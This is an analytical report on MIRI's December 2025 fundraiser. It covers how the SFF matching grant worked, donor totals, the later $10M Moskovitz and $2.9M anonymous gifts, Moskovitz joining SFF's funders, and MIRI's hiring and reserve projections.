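MIRI needed $6M to bring its reserves up to two years of spending. Donors would have to give $4.4M of that, and the SFF match would supply the other $1.6M. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10M, which it said would let it hire people and start projects much more quickly.

MIRI's middle budget for 2026 was $8M, including about $5.4M for staff. The budget was split by purpose into roughly $3.2M for outreach, $2.6M for operations, and $2.3M for research, mostly on technical governance. It allowed between $600,000 and $1M for new employees. MIRI thought faster growth could push its spending above $10M.

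The fundraiser also tested whether earlier donors would support the new strategy. MIRI couldn't say whether the communications team would hire one or two people or many more, partly because it didn't know what it could afford.

### How the match worked

Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had awarded MIRI $1,607,000, but Tallinn would pay only as much of it as MIRI raised from other people by 31 December. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the rules. An applicant proposes a matching rate, a deadline and the amount it hopes to raise. It can also ask for a certain amount without conditions, and the match then applies only to money beyond that amount. MIRI apparently didn't ask for any unconditional money, since its whole award depended on matching.

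Applicants accept these conditions partly because the software favours those who do. It first calculates what each applicant would receive without matching, and how much good the evaluators think that money would do. Then it adds its estimate of the outside donations the match would attract, and values the larger sum. It divides the second value by the first, multiplies every evaluator's valuation of the applicant by the result, and shares out the money again.

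Take the invented institute from the earlier example of the S-process. Ana values its first dollar at 10, and the value falls in a straight line to zero at $300,000. Suppose the institute would receive $100,000 without matching. The average value of those dollars is about 8.3, which makes 833,000 in total. If a one-for-one match attracts another $100,000, the average over the whole $200,000 is about 6.7 and the total is 1,333,000. The multiplier is therefore:

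1,333,000 / 833,000 = 1.6

The software now treats Ana as if she valued the institute's first dollar at 16. The multiplier is less than 2 because the second $100,000 does less good than the first.

Matching may not have helped MIRI much. Someone who worked part-time for SFF guessed in an online discussion that MIRI would have received somewhat less without it, but not a lot less. If so, matching explains little of the jump from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6M in 2025.

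The match covered donations from foundations and wealthy people, except Tallinn and any organisation he funded, even if the donors had planned to give before SFF announced the match. Only money that MIRI received by the deadline counted, not pledges.

SFF wanted its recipients to depend less on SFF's funders, and wanted other donors' choices to influence how much each recipient got. Another reply in the online discussion described matching as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's money had become so intense.

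How much the match added to a donation depended on how much other people gave. Another $100 was worth $200 to MIRI if it was going to fall short of $1.6M, but only $100 if it was going to raise that much anyway.

### A slow start and a late rush

In December MIRI seemed likely to fall far short of the full match. One supporter noticed that the public total was only $547,024, half of it from the match, and calculated that at that rate donations would reach about $368,000 by the deadline and MIRI would lose more than $1.2M of the match. The supporter wondered why MIRI wasn't promoting the fundraiser harder, and someone else guessed that it might have large donors ready to step in.

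MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on the final day. The total of $1,802,437 was enough to claim the whole match. The donations and the match together came to about $3.4M, or 57% of the target.

MIRI credited donors with rallying at the end to secure the match. That is plausible, because for much of December each dollar given seemed likely to bring in another. But many Americans give in the last days of December for tax reasons, so some of the rush would probably have happened anyway.

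MIRI probably reached the full match by a smaller margin than the final figures suggest. Its first count was just over $1.6M, and some of the money it later added to that count arrived in early 2026, too late to qualify under SFF's rules.

MIRI called this the strongest fundraising result in its history, but the total includes the matching funds. The donors themselves gave $1.8M, which was three times what they gave in 2019 but less than the $2.5M total for the winter 2017 fundraiser.

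| Donors in December 2025 | Number | Share of donations | Amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | about $1.12M | about $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | about $0.68M | about $3,500 |

These numbers are estimates. MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, so the true number of donors is probably higher and the average gift smaller. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more, which also raises the averages. The donors MIRI thanked by name include Edwin Evans, who offered a matching pledge with Tallinn in 2010, and Blake Borgeson, who joined Tallinn in funding some of SFF's 2024 grants.

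Returning donors gave nearly twice as much as all donors had given in 2019, so many people who had supported MIRI before the change of strategy, or soon after it, were still willing to give. This is a partial answer to MIRI's question about its old supporters, because MIRI did not say how many earlier donors gave nothing this time. New donors gave more than the entire 2019 fundraiser had raised. The book may have brought in many of them, though MIRI published nothing about their reasons.

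Even so, small donors could not support an organisation of MIRI's size, because their $1.8M would cover less than three months of its 2026 budget.

### The gifts of early 2026

After missing its target, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor contacted it and offered $2.9M to complete the fundraiser. This was roughly the shortfall in MIRI's first count, and donations it added later brought the total to $6.3M. MIRI did not say whether this donor was the investor behind the largest gift of 2021.

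Shortly afterwards, Moskovitz gave $10M. MIRI mentioned no conditions or time limits on either gift.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8M | 11% |
| Jaan Tallinn's match, through SFF | $1.6M | 10% |
| **Total** | **$16.3M** | |

Moskovitz's gift was about four times the $2.54M that SFF recommended for MIRI's own work from 2020 to 2025. It was also larger than Open Philanthropy's biggest grant to MIRI, $7.7M in 2020, and about two-thirds of the total Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI from 2016 to 2020. The anonymous cryptocurrency gift that MIRI announced in 2021 was larger than Moskovitz's, at $15.6M.

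### Was it a renewed Open Philanthropy grant?

Moskovitz may have paid from his personal money, through Good Ventures or through some other account. Someone at Coefficient Giving may also have advised him. MIRI's announcement does not settle either question, so there is no good reason to call the gift a renewed Open Philanthropy grant.

MIRI's April 2026 list of top contributors doesn't help, because it includes the $10M neither in Open Philanthropy's total nor under Moskovitz's own name.

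The best evidence about Moskovitz's motives is indirect. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts part of a New York Times article about Anthropic's first public sale of shares that November. Moskovitz was one of the company's earliest investors and had attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. He had also donated to OpenAI early on, but fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial.

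The New York Times reported that Moskovitz had written several times on social media that AI, and Anthropic in particular, was advancing too quickly for society to control. Anthropic was about to raise more than $80 billion from the sale. The newspaper expected Moskovitz's investment to be worth billions, but said the moment seemed to worry him deeply.

Someone with this worry has an obvious reason to support an organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Financial interest is an unlikely motive, because shares in Anthropic would probably lose much of their value if governments imposed the halt MIRI wants. But the article appeared months after the gift and was about Anthropic. The view that AI is moving too fast is also much milder than MIRI's position, so the gift doesn't show that Moskovitz agrees with MIRI about how likely disaster is or what governments should do.

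### Moskovitz joins SFF's funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named Tallinn as the only funder when it opened its 2026 rounds. Moskovitz had joined him by the time SFF published the results of the main round. SFF expects that round to distribute $63.64M, more than twice the upper end of its earlier estimate of $14M to $28M.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants totaling about $34M from Tallinn and $29M from Moskovitz. Tallinn's part alone exceeds the original estimate for the round.

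Moskovitz contributed to about 70 grants, all jointly with Tallinn, but the two did not simply split the cost. The table gives some examples. Tallinn's amounts include matching pledges, and Moskovitz made none.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
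| Agent Foundations Field Network | $37,000 | $166,000 |
| METR | $2,201,000 | none |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | none |

Moskovitz gave his largest grant in the round to Lightcone, although Good Ventures had stopped supporting it two years earlier. He also helped pay for agent foundations research by former MIRI staff and for a group that campaigns to halt AI development.

The gift to MIRI was therefore not Moskovitz's only gift of this kind, and he was willing to fund such groups through SFF's process as well as by choosing a recipient himself. SFF's list names him but not the account the money came from, so it doesn't show whether he bypassed Good Ventures.

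Now that Moskovitz also gives through SFF, it is less clearly Tallinn's route for giving, with Open Philanthropy as Moskovitz's. In the 2026 main round, Moskovitz provided about 46% of the total and about four-fifths of the money for the two projects that MIRI hosts. Neither man funded MIRI's own work in that round, so the $10M gift was separate from the round.

If MIRI receives another SFF grant, part of the money could come from Moskovitz. But his donations to MIRI might no longer count toward a match, because SFF doesn't match donations from people who fund the same round.

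### Hiring and reserves

MIRI used some of its new freedom to hire for its communications team. In the job notice, it promised "a year of ambitious experimentation" in 2026 and said that preparing the book had forced it to neglect other work. The openings included a managing editor, a staff writer and someone to develop reliable ways of reaching new audiences.

MIRI expected most of the salaries to be between $80,000 and $160,000, but it was willing to consider far more for exceptional candidates, such as $500,000 a year for a national media figure. At the usual salaries, the money it had budgeted for new employees would pay for roughly four to twelve people, before taxes and benefits. A media figure at $500,000 would take at least half of that budget. MIRI has since stopped accepting applications.

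MIRI said that the fundraiser and the two later gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Its published figures suggest slightly less. It had expected to hold $10M at the end of 2025, and the $16.3M in new money would bring that to $26.3M, or about 2.6 times as much. Its audited accounts for 2025 suggest a similar total.

Without Moskovitz's gift, MIRI would have had $16.3M, almost exactly its target of two years' spending. The gift gave it room to grow beyond its planned budget. The next table shows what would remain at two levels of spending, assuming no further donations or investment gains.

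| Yearly spending | Two-year target | Left at end of 2026 | Left at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8M | $16M | $18.3M | $10.3M |
| $10M | $20M | $16.3M | $6.3M |

If MIRI spent $8M a year, the money would last until about spring 2029 and would not fall below MIRI's target until 2027. If it spent $10M a year, it would be $3.7M short of the target at the end of 2026. MIRI might therefore soon need another fundraiser to meet its own target if it grew as quickly as its higher projection allowed.

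MIRI's activities since June do little to show which projection is closer. Besides the AI StopWatch news service, *MIRI updates* includes a memo on China's willingness to discuss global AI governance, revised in October, and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book. The giveaway would cost very little compared with a budget of $8M, and the larger expense is the staff who produce the rest.
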